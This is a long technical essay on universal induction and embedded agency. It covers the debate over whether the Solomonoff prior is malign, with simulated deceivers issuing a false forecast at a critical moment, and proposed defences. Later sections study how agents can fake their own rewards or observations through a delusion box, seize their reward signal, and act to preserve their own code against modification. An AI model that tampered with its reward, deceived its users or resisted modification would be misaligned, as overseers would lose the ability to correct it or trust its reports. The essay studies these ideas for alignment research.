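The same report can also move two reasonable people's beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose both give a political claim a probability of 50%. One expects a newspaper to print the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false, and moves to 90% on reading it. The other expects the newspaper to print it 50% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false, and moves to about 45%.

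Suspecting deception is sound when the suspicion is based on how often such reports are wrong and further evidence could count against it. Jaynes and a colleague once announced a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, and other researchers found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans than that the method worked. Jaynes and his colleague then gave away their programs so that doubters could try them on data they chose themselves, and the method gained acceptance.

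Independent checks work because each one requires another deception. If four unconnected hosts report perfect scores, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of being fooled, four separate tricks have a prior probability of one in a trillion. Telepathy is then 100 times more likely than the tricks. But if there was a one-in-a-million chance that a single conspiracy controlled every host, the conspiracy remains 10,000 times more likely than telepathy however many hosts report, because it affects them all, like the shared power supply of the three thermometers.

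Belief in a conspiracy becomes immune to evidence when the believer enlarges the conspiracy after every check without making it less probable. Giving the rival claim a prior of zero has the same effect, which is why *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), the chapter that contains the telepathy case, calls zero "too dogmatic". Universal induction avoids both errors in principle, because it gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero weight and gives less weight to conspiracies that take more bits to describe.

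### How many bits does a staged world take?

The simplest sceptical hypothesis adds a deceiver to the ordinary account: "run the usual world until time t, then show something else". This needs the whole ordinary program plus the time and the substitute, so it is always longer. If the addition takes 30 bits, it starts at odds of a billion to one against. (A deception that never shows in the record keeps those odds forever, like the inverted light sensor.)

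A staged world can compete only if the deceivers don't have to be written in. They might arise from the laws of some other world, as people presumably arose from the laws of this one. A program for the ordinary account then has three parts, and so does a program for the staged account:

ordinary = our laws + our starting state + where to find the sensor

staged = outer laws + outer starting state + where to find the staged copy

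A program that computes a whole universe must still print the readings of one particular camera, so it has to specify a place, a time and a way of turning matter into bits. A universe has a very large number of locations, N, and picking one takes about log N bits.

Wei Dai set out this accounting in an exchange with Cole Wyeth, who reproduces it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). In Wei Dai's version, the two worlds share the same laws, and the outer one contains a civilisation that runs a trillion copies of ours, with hidden machinery for interfering at crucial moments. The program doesn't need to describe that machinery, because the civilisation builds it.

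According to a reply under Wyeth's post, a trillion copies do not necessarily give a trillionfold advantage, or 40 bits. If a program can find the copies by a short description such as "the simulations", it needs another 40 bits to specify which one, which cancels the gain. The number of copies helps only when a program would otherwise have to find a single copy by its coordinates.

### Christiano's argument

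Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that accounts in which someone stages the observations may hold most of the weight whenever someone uses the universal prior for an important decision. People now call this the *malign prior* argument.

Very short programs can compute rich worlds. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. Some of these worlds will contain beings with goals, who will eventually work out their own physics and notice how simple it is. They will realise that the universal prior includes programs that compute their world, and that some of these programs print what happens at particular places in that world. By controlling what happens at those places, they could control part of the prior.

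They might then look for other worlds where somebody relies on the universal prior, work out what record that person's predictor is receiving, and write the same record in their own world. Their programs would predict well and so keep their weight. At a time they chose, they would write something false to sway whoever was relying on the forecast. No signal passes between the worlds. The beings exist only in the ideal predictor's calculation, and they influence it because it works out what they would write.

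They don't all need to bother, either. If only one such civilisation in 100 tries it, its programs lose about seven bits.

The argument comes down to a comparison of lengths. Let L be the length of the ordinary account of the record. Let C be the number of bits it takes to specify a simple world with beings who attempt this and find a suitable place to write. They don't copy records at random, since most possible records (the view from inside a star, say) are of no use to anyone. They copy only records on which important decisions depend. Suppose that such records make up a share 2^(−A) of the universal prior. Picking out our record from among them takes A fewer bits than picking it out from all records, so

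staged = C + L − A,

and the staged account is shorter than the ordinary one whenever A is greater than C. Participants in the debate call this saving the *anthropic update*.

One critic of the argument guessed that C is 96 bits: 18 for the beings to arise, 18 for a program that has printed nothing before they act, 40 for them to guess correctly where it will read, 15 for them to decide to copy other people's records, and 5 for them to decide to lie. Nobody has a good estimate of A. The staged account would lead by 24 bits, or about 17 million to one, if A were 120, but it would trail by 26 bits if A were 70.

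The critic wanted to compare C with a program that makes the same saving without deceivers, by searching directly for records on which important decisions depend. The critic guessed that this would take 30 bits, which would give the program 2^66 times as much weight as the staged account, and it would never make deliberately false predictions. Christiano replied that a mark left on purpose is probably easier for a program to find than "an important decision". The critic then lowered the 40-bit estimate to 25. The critic's range for that item had run from 18 to 150 bits, so these figures mainly show what would settle the question.

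### Could the deceivers find the right place to write?

Michael Cohen raised a more basic objection in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). The machine writes its output on a tape that nothing in the simulated world can read. In his example, it has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants therefore face 3^80 equally likely possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which neither experiments nor intelligence can reduce.

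Christiano replied in the same discussion that the ordinary account has this problem too. Very few output rules extract anything coherent from a world, and even fewer read the magnetised spots on one hard drive on one planet. Rules that pick out something conspicuous, such as the most energetic events in the universe, should be more common. The inhabitants can write their message in many conspicuous places at once, although they will never learn whether any of these attempts worked.

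Cohen's limit applies to each guess, but Christiano seems to be right that the deceivers need only do better than an ordinary camera, which nobody built with any output rule in mind. How much better they would do depends on what the set of short programs contains, and both sides are relying on intuition about that.

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), nostalgebraist objects that because the universal prior is uncomputable, beings inside a computable world can't use it or simulate anyone who does. It is therefore unclear what it means for them to search for worlds where somebody uses it. Someone replied in the same discussion that understanding a predictor well enough to influence it may take much less computing power than running it. This is plausible for the rough approximations that a physical predictor would use, but less clear for the ideal predictor,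 whose exact forecasts no program can compute.

David Matolcsi thinks the worry doesn't depend on the universal prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he gives a more general argument for the same worry. If he is right, rejecting Solomonoff induction would not be enough to avoid the problem.

Wyeth had long rejected Christiano's argument because a predictor that gives weight to a simulation for good reasons is reasoning well. Conversations at a 2025 conference partly changed Wyeth's mind. The prior in universal induction doesn't assume that the predictor is running on a computer. It allows for observations from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so it assigns a low probability to the predictor being attached to somebody who makes decisions. People already expect this of their own instruments. Deceivers who care only about decision-makers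 benefit from that misplaced low probability, and this benefit is the saving A.

Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The outer world has to be simple and produce intelligent life early, because a late moment in its history may take many bits to specify. That life has to care a great deal about worlds it can never visit, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival deceivers in other worlds. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The question remains open. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate that Abram Demski last edited in February 2026, lists ten contributions on various sides, the latest by Wyeth.

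Wyeth also argues that the suspicion should fade. Each staged account must specify when the interference will happen, and is eliminated if that time passes without it. Wei Dai suggested that the deceivers could keep starting fresh copies, but a program for a later copy needs bits to specify which one. The remaining weight shrinks very slowly. Under one standard way of coding times, it is proportional to 1/log n after n observations, so it only halves between the thousandth observation and the millionth. With true description lengths, it falls even more slowly.

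### One false forecast at a bad moment

The loss bound limits what any of these deceivers can do. Suppose a dam's operators ask whether a gate will hold. The staged account leads the ordinary one by 24 bits, and the two have made the same predictions about every reading for years. Now the ordinary account predicts that the gate will fail, while the staged account predicts that it will hold. The mixture gives a 99.99999% probability that the gate will hold, but it fails.

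The predictor loses 24 bits, and the staged account is permanently ruled out. If several staged accounts had shared the lead and made their false predictions on different days, the total loss would still have been about 24 bits, with at most about 24 wrong guesses in total. This is excellent performance by the standards of prediction, but it does not prevent the flood in the valley below the dam.

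Commenters under Wyeth's post argued about this. One trusted the bound, even with limits on program length and running time. Another replied that a program with its own goals can predict perfectly for any length of time and make its errors only when they matter, and said they might pay $400 for an explanation of why the bound rules this out.

The second commenter also mentioned forecasts that nobody tests. If the operators ask what would happen if they opened the gate, and leave it shut because of the answer, no observation ever contradicts that answer. The staged account loses no probability for a false forecast of this kind, so it could produce one every day.

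### Zoo Earths

If the problem arises because the prior makes it unlikely that the predictor is a device someone uses, an obvious fix is to build that fact into the prior. The predictor would identify the physical devices in the universe that have received this record and predict what such devices receive next. The ordinary account would then also get the saving A.

Jessica Taylor found that this only changes the form of the attack. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, she imagines aliens who build many such devices, feed each of them a record like ours, and follow it with a message that serves the aliens' purposes. In case the predictor could learn to disregard simulations, Taylor replaces them with real planets, kept as zoos, where tiny hidden machines influence what the inhabitants write. If there are 999 zoo Earths and one natural Earth, and their records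 are identical so far, the predictor on each assigns a probability of 99.9% to the keepers' message.

On 999 of the planets, that forecast is correct. As Vanessa Kosoy commented, someone who thinks such copies probably exist is rational to take the possibility seriously, much as Jaynes was right to suspect a trick. The forecast is a disaster only for the natural Earth, whose people would act on a message from aliens who are nowhere near them.

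One could instead weight each planet by how much its decisions affect. If the natural Earth has a million times the influence of a zoo Earth, the 999 zoos together get only 0.1% of the weight. But somebody has to define influence before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. If the definition overvalues some region of empty space, the keepers can put a zoo in charge of it. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the definition right.

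### Charging for computing time

Universal induction doesn't penalize a program for running longer, so a staged account can compute an outer universe without losing weight. A *speed prior* gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002, and *Learning Universal Predictors* lists it among the approximations to Solomonoff induction. In one version, the predictor divides each program's weight by the number of steps it takes, so doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program's length. If the outer universe took 10^30 times as many steps to compute as ours, the staged account would lose about 100 bits, more than enough to cancel a 24-bit lead.

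Taylor doubts that this would work. A program could reason in general terms about how likely Earth is to be in a zoo and what the keepers would want to say, which might take little time, instead of computing the zoo and its keepers in detail. A commenter asked how such a program could predict what the aliens would write without simulating them. It would presumably have to guess, and a worse guess would make the deception less effective.

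Another drawback of a strict time limit came up in the 2025 discussion. Computing our own universe takes an enormous number of steps, so the limit would exclude the true physics along with the outer worlds, leaving only shortcuts. One commenter accepted this because most of science consists of shortcuts anyway. The other worried that the best shortcut might be a general-purpose reasoner with its own goals, in which case the deceiver could exist without an outer world.

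### Acting only when the hypotheses agree

Kosoy's comment on Taylor's post suggests tolerating the staged accounts. The first step is to ensure that the true account has a weight comparable to theirs, for instance by letting programs refer to the predictor's own code using few bits. The second is to rely on forecasts only where the leading accounts agree. A staged account can do harm only when its forecasts differ from those of the true account, and the predictor can detect that disagreement.

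Suppose a predictor starts with 1,000 deterministic hypotheses, one of them true. If it follows the majority of the hypotheses not yet ruled out, as in online classification, it makes at most nine wrong guesses. If it is more cautious and answers only when they all agree, it never guesses wrong, but it may decline to answer 999 times, because each disagreement might eliminate only one hypothesis. Learning theorists call the cautious approach *KWIK* learning, for "knows what it knows".

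A cautious predictor, which answers only when its hypotheses agree, must also include enough of them to cover the true one. If the true hypothesis is 24 bits behind the leading one, the predictor must include every hypothesis with at least one 17-millionth of the leader's weight. There may be millions of these, and disagreement from any of them can prevent an answer. Hypotheses that involve chance may never agree exactly, so someone has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

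Each refusal helps only if the true answer then arrives and rules out the wrong hypotheses. The dam's operators can learn tomorrow's water level by waiting, but to learn what would happen if they opened the gate, they have to open it.

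## What changes when the predictor is part of the world it observes?

The adversaries discussed so far could feed the predictor any bits they liked, but they couldn't alter the predictor. In the standard set-up, bits arrive from outside through a single input, and nothing in the world can alter the record of past bits or the calculation of the next forecast.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, adds actions to this set-up. At each step it receives an observation and a numerical reward, drops the programs that predicted something else, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him.

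A robot is an *embedded agent*, meaning that its sensors, memory and computation are physical parts of the world it reasons about, so events in that world can interfere with them. A falling branch can crack its camera, an intruder can edit its memory, and an overheated processor can make arithmetic errors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent's models must fit inside the world they describe, and that the agent must reason about itself as another physical system, made of parts that can change or work against each other.

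### Camera, memory and processor

The cracked camera is the easy case because a computable process still generates the altered input. The convergence theorem therefore applies, as it does with static or crossed wires.

An altered memory is harder to analyze, because the theorems assume that the predictor calculates from the bits it received. Still, a single edit does limited damage. If an intruder flips ten bits in a stored record of a million and later observations arrive intact, the predictor has the same record as if the sensor had misreported those ten bits. The earlier bound on ten flips therefore applies, and the edit adds about 178 bits to the limit on total loss.

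Repeated edits are worse. The loss bound comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive bits to get M(x), which works only if each forecast uses the previous record plus one new bit. If someone wipes the memory every night, the forecasts are no longer based on successive prefixes of a single x. A predictor that incurs 1,000 bits of loss while learning about its surroundings could incur that loss again every day, and the total would grow without limit.

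*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies agents whose memory the environment can modify. Such an agent can catch some forgeries because its record includes its own actions. For example, a recorded left turn is suspect if the agent's code would have turned right. But a forger with a copy of the code can write a history containing only actions the code would have taken. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Orseau and Ring concluded that agents can't always be certain whether something has modified their memory.

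They also constructed an environment in which every deterministic agent gets no reward, while an agent that acts at random gets some. One way to do this is to arrange ten actions in a circle, wipe the agent's memory after every action, and reward it only for choosing the action that follows its previous one in the circle. With its memory wiped, a deterministic agent makes the same choice every time and never gets the reward, while an agent that chooses at random gets it one time in ten.

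Hibbard thinks a realistic agent would have some secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor change, and a larger vulnerable memory. The secure memory could hold a secret key and a 64-bit fingerprint of the vulnerable memory's contents. An intruder who edited those contents without the key would have about one chance in 18 billion billion of matching the fingerprint. If the fingerprint didn't match, the agent would know about the edit, but not necessarily what the memory used to contain.

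The theorems don't cover damage to the processor, because they describe M's forecasts and a damaged machine gives different ones. Suppose a fault makes the machine report 1 − p whenever it calculates p. As M becomes more certain of the correct bit, the machine reports a probability closer to 0 for that bit, and its log loss grows without limit, even though the record still contains everything needed to predict well.

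### Tiles and colours

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI alignment, argues in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* that the leading models of induction are badly equipped to predict damage to themselves before it happens and plan around it, because they don't let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world.

His example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives colours in groups of four:

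CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Here C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai supposes that it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid, in which every tile is white, black or grey and changes according to fixed laws. It also supposes that each group of colours shows, in order, the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses then fit the data.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
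| How tiles appear | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| How tiles change | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. A white tile between a white and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white one | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |

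Hypotheses A and B differ on the third group, CYCM, in which the northern tile looks cyan. Under Hypothesis A the tile has turned black, which requires extra clauses in the laws. Under Hypothesis B it is grey, and Cai's view to the north is faulty. They also predict different colours later on, so more data could distinguish them, which was not possible with the honest and inverted light sensors.

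Bensinger calls the first row of the table a *bridge hypothesis*, a revisable belief about how states of the modelled world give rise to the agent's own observations. A simpler bridge may require more complicated physics, and vice versa. If bridges can be arbitrarily complicated, the agent might conclude that the universe consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If bridges have to be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

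So far the example repeats the earlier pairing of a world with an observation channel, and universal induction already contains programs for both of Cai's hypotheses. Bensinger adds that Cai's model shows Cai as one black tile, which is far too simple to carry out Cai's reasoning. To predict its own behaviour reliably, Cai also needs a bridge between its experiences and whatever physically produces them. Critics object that universal induction has only one fixed bridge, in which the agent observes whatever the program prints.

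Suppose a technician is going to paint a robot's camera lens with clear blue varnish at noon tomorrow. The robot has read the work order and has watched the technician do the same to other cameras. It should expect blue pictures from noon onward.

At least two programs could explain the robot's pictures so far, and both simulate the room, the technician and the tin of varnish. The *chip program* follows light through the lens and prints what the chip behind it registers. The *window program* prints the view from the camera's position, as if nothing were in the way. From noon onwards, the chip program prints blue pictures and the window program prints the usual colours.

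If the lens has always been spotless, nothing in the record favours either program, so the shorter one leads. Say that the window program is 200 bits shorter because it leaves out the lens and the chip. Universal induction would then expect the usual colours after noon, and the first blue picture would come as a surprise. (The surprise might cost fewer than 200 bits. A patched window program that tints everything blue from noon might be only 40 bits longer than the plain one.)

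But real lenses get wet and dusty. If the window program needs 20 more bits than the chip program to account for each raindrop on the lens, ten drops cancel the window program's 200-bit lead. Two more put the chip program ahead by 40 bits, or about a trillion to one, and the predictor now expects blue pictures. It has learned how its observations arise without a separate bridge hypothesis.

A reasoner with explicit bridge hypotheses could believe from the start that its pictures are what the chip registers, if its designers gave that hypothesis a high prior probability. It would then expect blue pictures even with a clean lens. This is an advantage when the first mistake matters most. But someone has to decide how much prior probability each bridge hypothesis gets, and Bensinger presents naturalised induction, the project of formalising this kind of reasoning, as an open problem.

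### Is a damaged robot just another environment?

Critics of AIXI illustrate the danger with an AIXI robot that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. They say the robot can't consider that its observations might stop, because its hypotheses are programs that print forever. Even if we added programs that halt, the halt instruction would take extra bits, and nothing in the robot's experience so far could justify those bits.

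This claim is too strong for M, which assigns some probability to the observations ending because some of its programs stop producing output. The chip program might stop without any special instruction if an anvil crushed the chip, since there would be no chip left to read. Normalisation helps against an adversary who writes half the record, but here it removes the probability of an ending, and with it the most direct way to predict one.

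An anonymous specialist in AIXI replied to the critics at length, complaining that they write about AIXI as an agent but cite guarantees for sequence prediction. The specialist then imagined AIXI running on a fantastic new chip inside a robot, receiving its rewards by radio, and answered the objections about death, self-knowledge and damage.

The specialist saw no real difference between death as an end to all observations and a permanent observation of "black" with a fixed reward, perhaps the worst possible. AIXI's mixture includes programs that predict this permanent observation and reward. AIXI might still drop the anvil before learning that anvils are dangerous, but so might any learner, and knowing its own algorithm wouldn't help.

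The specialist accepted that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but doubted that any agent can. People don't understand every detail of their own minds either, but they manage by learning how their observations depend on their actions, as AIXI does.

Suppose a robot controlled by AIXI is damaged, so that from step 718 onwards the command to stretch out the left arm stretches out the right one. An environment in which a command's effect changes partway through is still a single environment, and AIXI's mixture contains it as long as a program can compute the change. The same goes for any computable change to the sensors. If the change isn't computable, every other agent will have trouble with it too. The chip running AIXI needs no upgrades, because it can already compute uncomputable functions, and AIXI can learn to improve the rest of the robot.

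The specialist conceded that AIXI might learn to seize its own reward signal, which would not be wrong by AIXI's standards. Its designers would have to discourage this early with very low rewards and some deception, much as adults teach children. This might be easier with AIXI than with teenagers, because AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational, but it might be very hard to keep up over long periods.

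I think the specialist's side has the stronger argument about the painted lens. Blue varnish changes the observations in a computable way, so the convergence theorem applies and the total error is limited. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct forecast at noon, which depends on whether the predictor has made enough observations by then.

The reply covers less about the chip than it seems to. AIXI can plan around an accident beforehand, because "after the anvil falls, no command has any effect" describes a computable environment. But the specialist treats AIXI as a policy chosen at the start and then followed, and damage to the chip can stop the robot from following it. If the anvil destroys half the record but leaves the chip running, the robot will keep issuing commands calculated from a false history, and no theorem about AIXI applies to those commands. Unlike the fantastic chip,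 an ordinary processor can also benefit from upgrades, and an agent that assumes it will always calculate as it does now may undervalue them.

### Choosing a rule instead of a forecast

Supporters of *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, think the agent needs no special bridge hypotheses. An updateless agent chooses a complete rule for turning inputs into actions by working out what would happen in each possible universe if its decision algorithm followed that rule.

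The argument starts from the physical consequences of mathematical facts. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that a computer searching for a counterexample will never find one, whatever the computer is made of. What a decision algorithm outputs for a given input is also a mathematical fact, so it has consequences wherever a physical object runs the algorithm. We're often unsure whether an object runs a particular calculation, but any intelligent agent has to deal with that uncertainty anyway, if only to use mathematics in the physical world. Supporters see no extra problem when the object is the agent itself.

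They expect such an agent to leave the anvil alone because its preferences are about the universe rather than a reward signal. If the anvil crushed the robot, less of the universe would depend on the agent's decisions.

The painted lens also poses little difficulty, as long as the input keeps its format. The agent considers universes in which the technician paints the lens. It works out that its algorithm would then receive blue-tinted pictures, and chooses a rule that accounts for the tint, such as treating a purplish cable as red.

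One critic objected that the theory doesn't cover cases where nothing settles in advance what counts as the agent's senses. A supporter replied that a preprocessor could convert sensory data to a digital format before the algorithm receives it, and asked why anyone needed to handle such cases. The critic asked how an agent that gained a new sensor would remap its inputs. One could treat the upgraded agent as a successor that the old one builds, but the critic thought this would run into other unsolved problems. The critic also asked which universes to consider and how to weigh them, how to find the agent's own algorithm inside a universe, and how to reason about a universe too large to simulate. The supporter agreed that the weighting was unsolved, but thought that reducing one problem to another that needs solving anyway was as good as solving it, a view the critic didn't share.

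Even if the supporters are right, this theory is about decisions. It gives the robot a sensible way to act on blue pictures, but it doesn't fix a predictor that has to forecast whether the pictures will be blue.

### The delusion box

An agent that can act can also alter its own observations. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave imaginary agents a *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's input. With every action, the agent also sends the box a program, which the box runs to turn the real observation into the one the agent receives. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

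Ring and Orseau compared four agents. All of them learn from a weighted set of programs, as AIXI does, but they want different things.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Writes the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
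| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces the world with a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much its observations rule out | Avoids constant use of the box |

An agent may use the box without being sure that it exists. The reinforcement-learning agent starts using it when the probability it assigns to the box exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is one half, the threshold is two-thirds. The goal-seeking agent may start at a much lower probability, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If it can fake success in three steps and would need 13 to achieve the real thing, a probability of one in 1,024 is enough.

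The prediction-seeking agent is the most relevant here because its only aim is to predict correctly, and it can use universal induction to do so. It makes mistakes while it learns how the real world works, but it can avoid further mistakes by no longer observing the real world and instead predicting a record that it writes itself. Its predictions of that record are correct, so its log loss falls to almost zero.

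The knowledge-seeking agent tries to get observations that eliminate as many programs as possible. The box can't provide these for long, because the agent programmed it and can predict its output. Ring and Orseau therefore think this agent may be the best suited to a world like ours. They argue for most of these results rather than proving them.

In a second version, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code, so an agent that relies on faked observations risks being modified. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only alternative to the agent's own code is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing. The ideal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. It needs to fake only its reward, so it can still watch for threats. The prediction-seeking agent encounters surprises if it watches for threats,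 but can't see them if it fakes its input. The knowledge-seeking agent becomes more timid but still seeks information about the world.

Even in this version, an infinitely fast device outside the world runs the code. The environment can change what the agent calculates, but it can't cause errors in the calculation.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI treats its actions as free choices that no program has to explain. An obvious way to embed it would be to let the same program explain both what it does and what it sees. Researchers usually assume that this fails, but Wyeth and Hutter note that nobody seems to have analysed it in detail. They studied *joint AIXI*, which applies M to the whole alternating sequence

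a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ a₃ e₃ …

where each a is an action and each e is the observation and reward that follow it. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI adds it to the record and works out what M predicts next.

The agent's actions then become evidence about the world. Suppose two equally weighted programs remain. In one, the robot turns right with probability 90% and the door on the right is open. In the other, the robot turns right with probability 10% and the door is locked. When joint AIXI considers turning right, its probability that the door is open rises to 90%. AIXI would leave it at 50%, because it does not treat its choice of action as evidence about the door. Philosophers call joint AIXI's way of choosing *evidential decision theory*.

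Predicting actions and observations together could be useful for an embedded agent. For example, a single program that models a failing battery might predict both dim pictures and slow movements. But joint AIXI calculates its actions from M, which no program can compute, so the sequence of actions and observations may not come from any source in the mixture. The convergence theorem then gives no guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

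Their simple test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. In the joint sequence, every even bit therefore copies the odd bit before it, which is the example that M can fail to learn in the selected-bits theorems. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole series of rewards so far falls towards zero. AIXI's mixture always assigns that series at least a fixed positive probability, so joint AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate AIXI's.

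Normalisation repairs this for deterministic environments. The probability that normalised M assigns to the correct observation converges to 1 in any such environment that AIXI's mixture includes and that keeps producing observations, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

I think a more important open question is whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. An adversary supplies the action sequence that defeats it, but in practice joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never choose such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter would also like a proof of fast convergence for the actions the agent actually takes, to match what AIXI has.

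In another mixture, only observations change the weights. In the door example, considering a right turn would leave the two programs with equal weights. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's.

### Universes that contain the predictor

Joint AIXI's mixture may leave out the actual world, because that world contains joint AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a mixture that includes such worlds. They call a joint description of an agent and its environment a *universe*. If the mixture gives the true universe positive weight, its forecasts of both what the agent will see and what it will do converge with probability one.

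Adding the agent to its own hypotheses is circular, because it changes the mixture, which changes the agent, which then has to be added again. Meulemans and colleagues escape the circle with an oracle, an imaginary device that every program in the mixture can consult. It answers questions such as "does the predictor give the next 1 a probability above 60%?", and may answer at random if the probability is exactly 60%. They prove that a consistent set of answers exists. (Other researchers had already used a related device, the reflective oracle, for the same purpose.)

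The mixture then includes even a program that queries the oracle for the forecast and prints the opposite. The forecasts eventually settle at one half, and the oracle's random answers make the program's output as random as fair coin tosses.

Meulemans and colleagues mainly study cooperation between similar agents, but their reasoning also applies to damage. A universe with 50 identical robots has a shorter description than one with 50 different robots. A robot that has watched 49 others like it seize up after overheating could therefore expect to seize up too if it overheated, even if it never has before.

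An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also get stuck in a routine. It might start out believing that any departure from the routine is a sign that it lives in a universe with very low rewards. It then never departs from the routine, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic routine, some set of beliefs will keep an agent in it this way.

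Several proposals differ in how far they treat the agent as part of the world. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues published in 2023, predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines evidential choice with a version of Solomonoff induction that uses reflective oracles. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues construct are uncomputable, and their predictions of one another are guaranteed to be consistent only if they all consult the same oracle.

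Predicting one's own actions also doesn't protect the machinery that makes the predictions. Meulemans and colleagues set aside the possibility that the environment modifies the agent's policy, and their agent always updates on its complete and correct history. Orseau and Ring allow such changes in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their most extreme model, the agent is just bits in the environment's memory, and the environment carries out all the agent's computation. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

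## Does allowing a margin of error help?

An obvious way to cope with corrupted readings is to keep any program that matches most of the recorded bits, not just those that match all of them.

The crackpot argument, though wrong about Solomonoff's method, is right about a predictor that keeps every program at its original weight as long as the program disagrees with at most 2% of the readings so far. On the planet with small moons, eclipses darken 1% of the light sensor's readings. The sunshine theory, as a program that prints only 1s, gets that 1% wrong and stays within the 2% allowance. The eclipse theory gets every reading right but gains no advantage, because mismatches within the allowance carry no penalty. If the eclipse theory is 20 bits longer, its weight stays at about a millionth of the sunshine theory's, however many eclipses it predicts. Under ordinary universal induction, correctly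 predicting about three eclipses would cancel that handicap.

The forecasts get worse too. If the predictor considers only these two theories, it gives each eclipse a probability of about one in a million and incurs a loss of about 20 bits each time. Over a billion readings, ten million of them eclipses, the total loss is about 200 million bits, so the loss bound no longer holds.

Unused allowance also builds up. A program that has matched a million readings exactly can be wrong about the next 20,400 in a row before its mismatches exceed 2% of all readings. A staged account of a dam's instruments could make that many false forecasts in a row without losing any weight.

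A smaller allowance can make the predictor drop the correct theory. At 0.5%, it would drop the sunshine theory, but if the sensor also misreports 1% of readings at random, it would drop the eclipse theory too. The allowance has to be at least as large as the real error rate, and the predictor never drops a false theory whose errors stay within the allowance. At 50%, the predictor can learn nothing, because every record agrees with either all 0s or all 1s in at least half its places.

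Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, prove a general version of this. If a method accepts every hypothesis within a fixed distance of the data, then as data accumulate, the weights of hypotheses outside that distance go to zero and the weights of those inside it return to their prior proportions.

A margin of error alone does not penalize mismatches. Lengthening each program by the number of bits needed to list its mismatches gives ordinary universal induction, which already tolerates any number of mismatches with that penalty. More careful proposals keep some penalty.

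### Regularity and noise in a single record

Kolmogorov proposed splitting the charge in two. As *Orbits as Strong Models* (2026) describes it, one explains a record x by a finite set S that contains it, paying first to describe the set and then to pick x out of it. The second payment, log |S| bits, counts as noise. The *structure function*

h_x(α) = min log |S|, over sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α,

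gives the least noise attainable with a model of at most α bits.

Take a record of 1,000 readings with ten eclipses, and suppose that the moons' orbits take 60 bits to describe. Leaving out the bits that specify the record's length, three models compare as follows:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1,000 readings | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Any 1,000 readings with exactly ten 0s | 10 | 78 | 88 |
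| The orbits, which fix every reading | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A model whose total comes close to K(x) is a *sufficient statistic*. The simplest such model, the *minimal sufficient statistic*, divides the record into regularity (what the model describes) and noise (the rest). In this example, the minimal sufficient statistic is the orbit model. If the orbits took 100 bits, the model with ten 0s would have the lowest total, and the eclipses would count as noise. After 2,000 readings with 20 eclipses, the model with twenty 0s would total about 169 bits, more than the 100 for the orbits, so the eclipses would count as regularity again.

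This is the same trade-off between length and fit that determined when the eclipse theory overtook its rival. The structure function also explicitly identifies which part of the record is noise, which M's forecasts don't do. But "noise" here means any data that takes fewer bits to list than to explain, which can include a rare real event.

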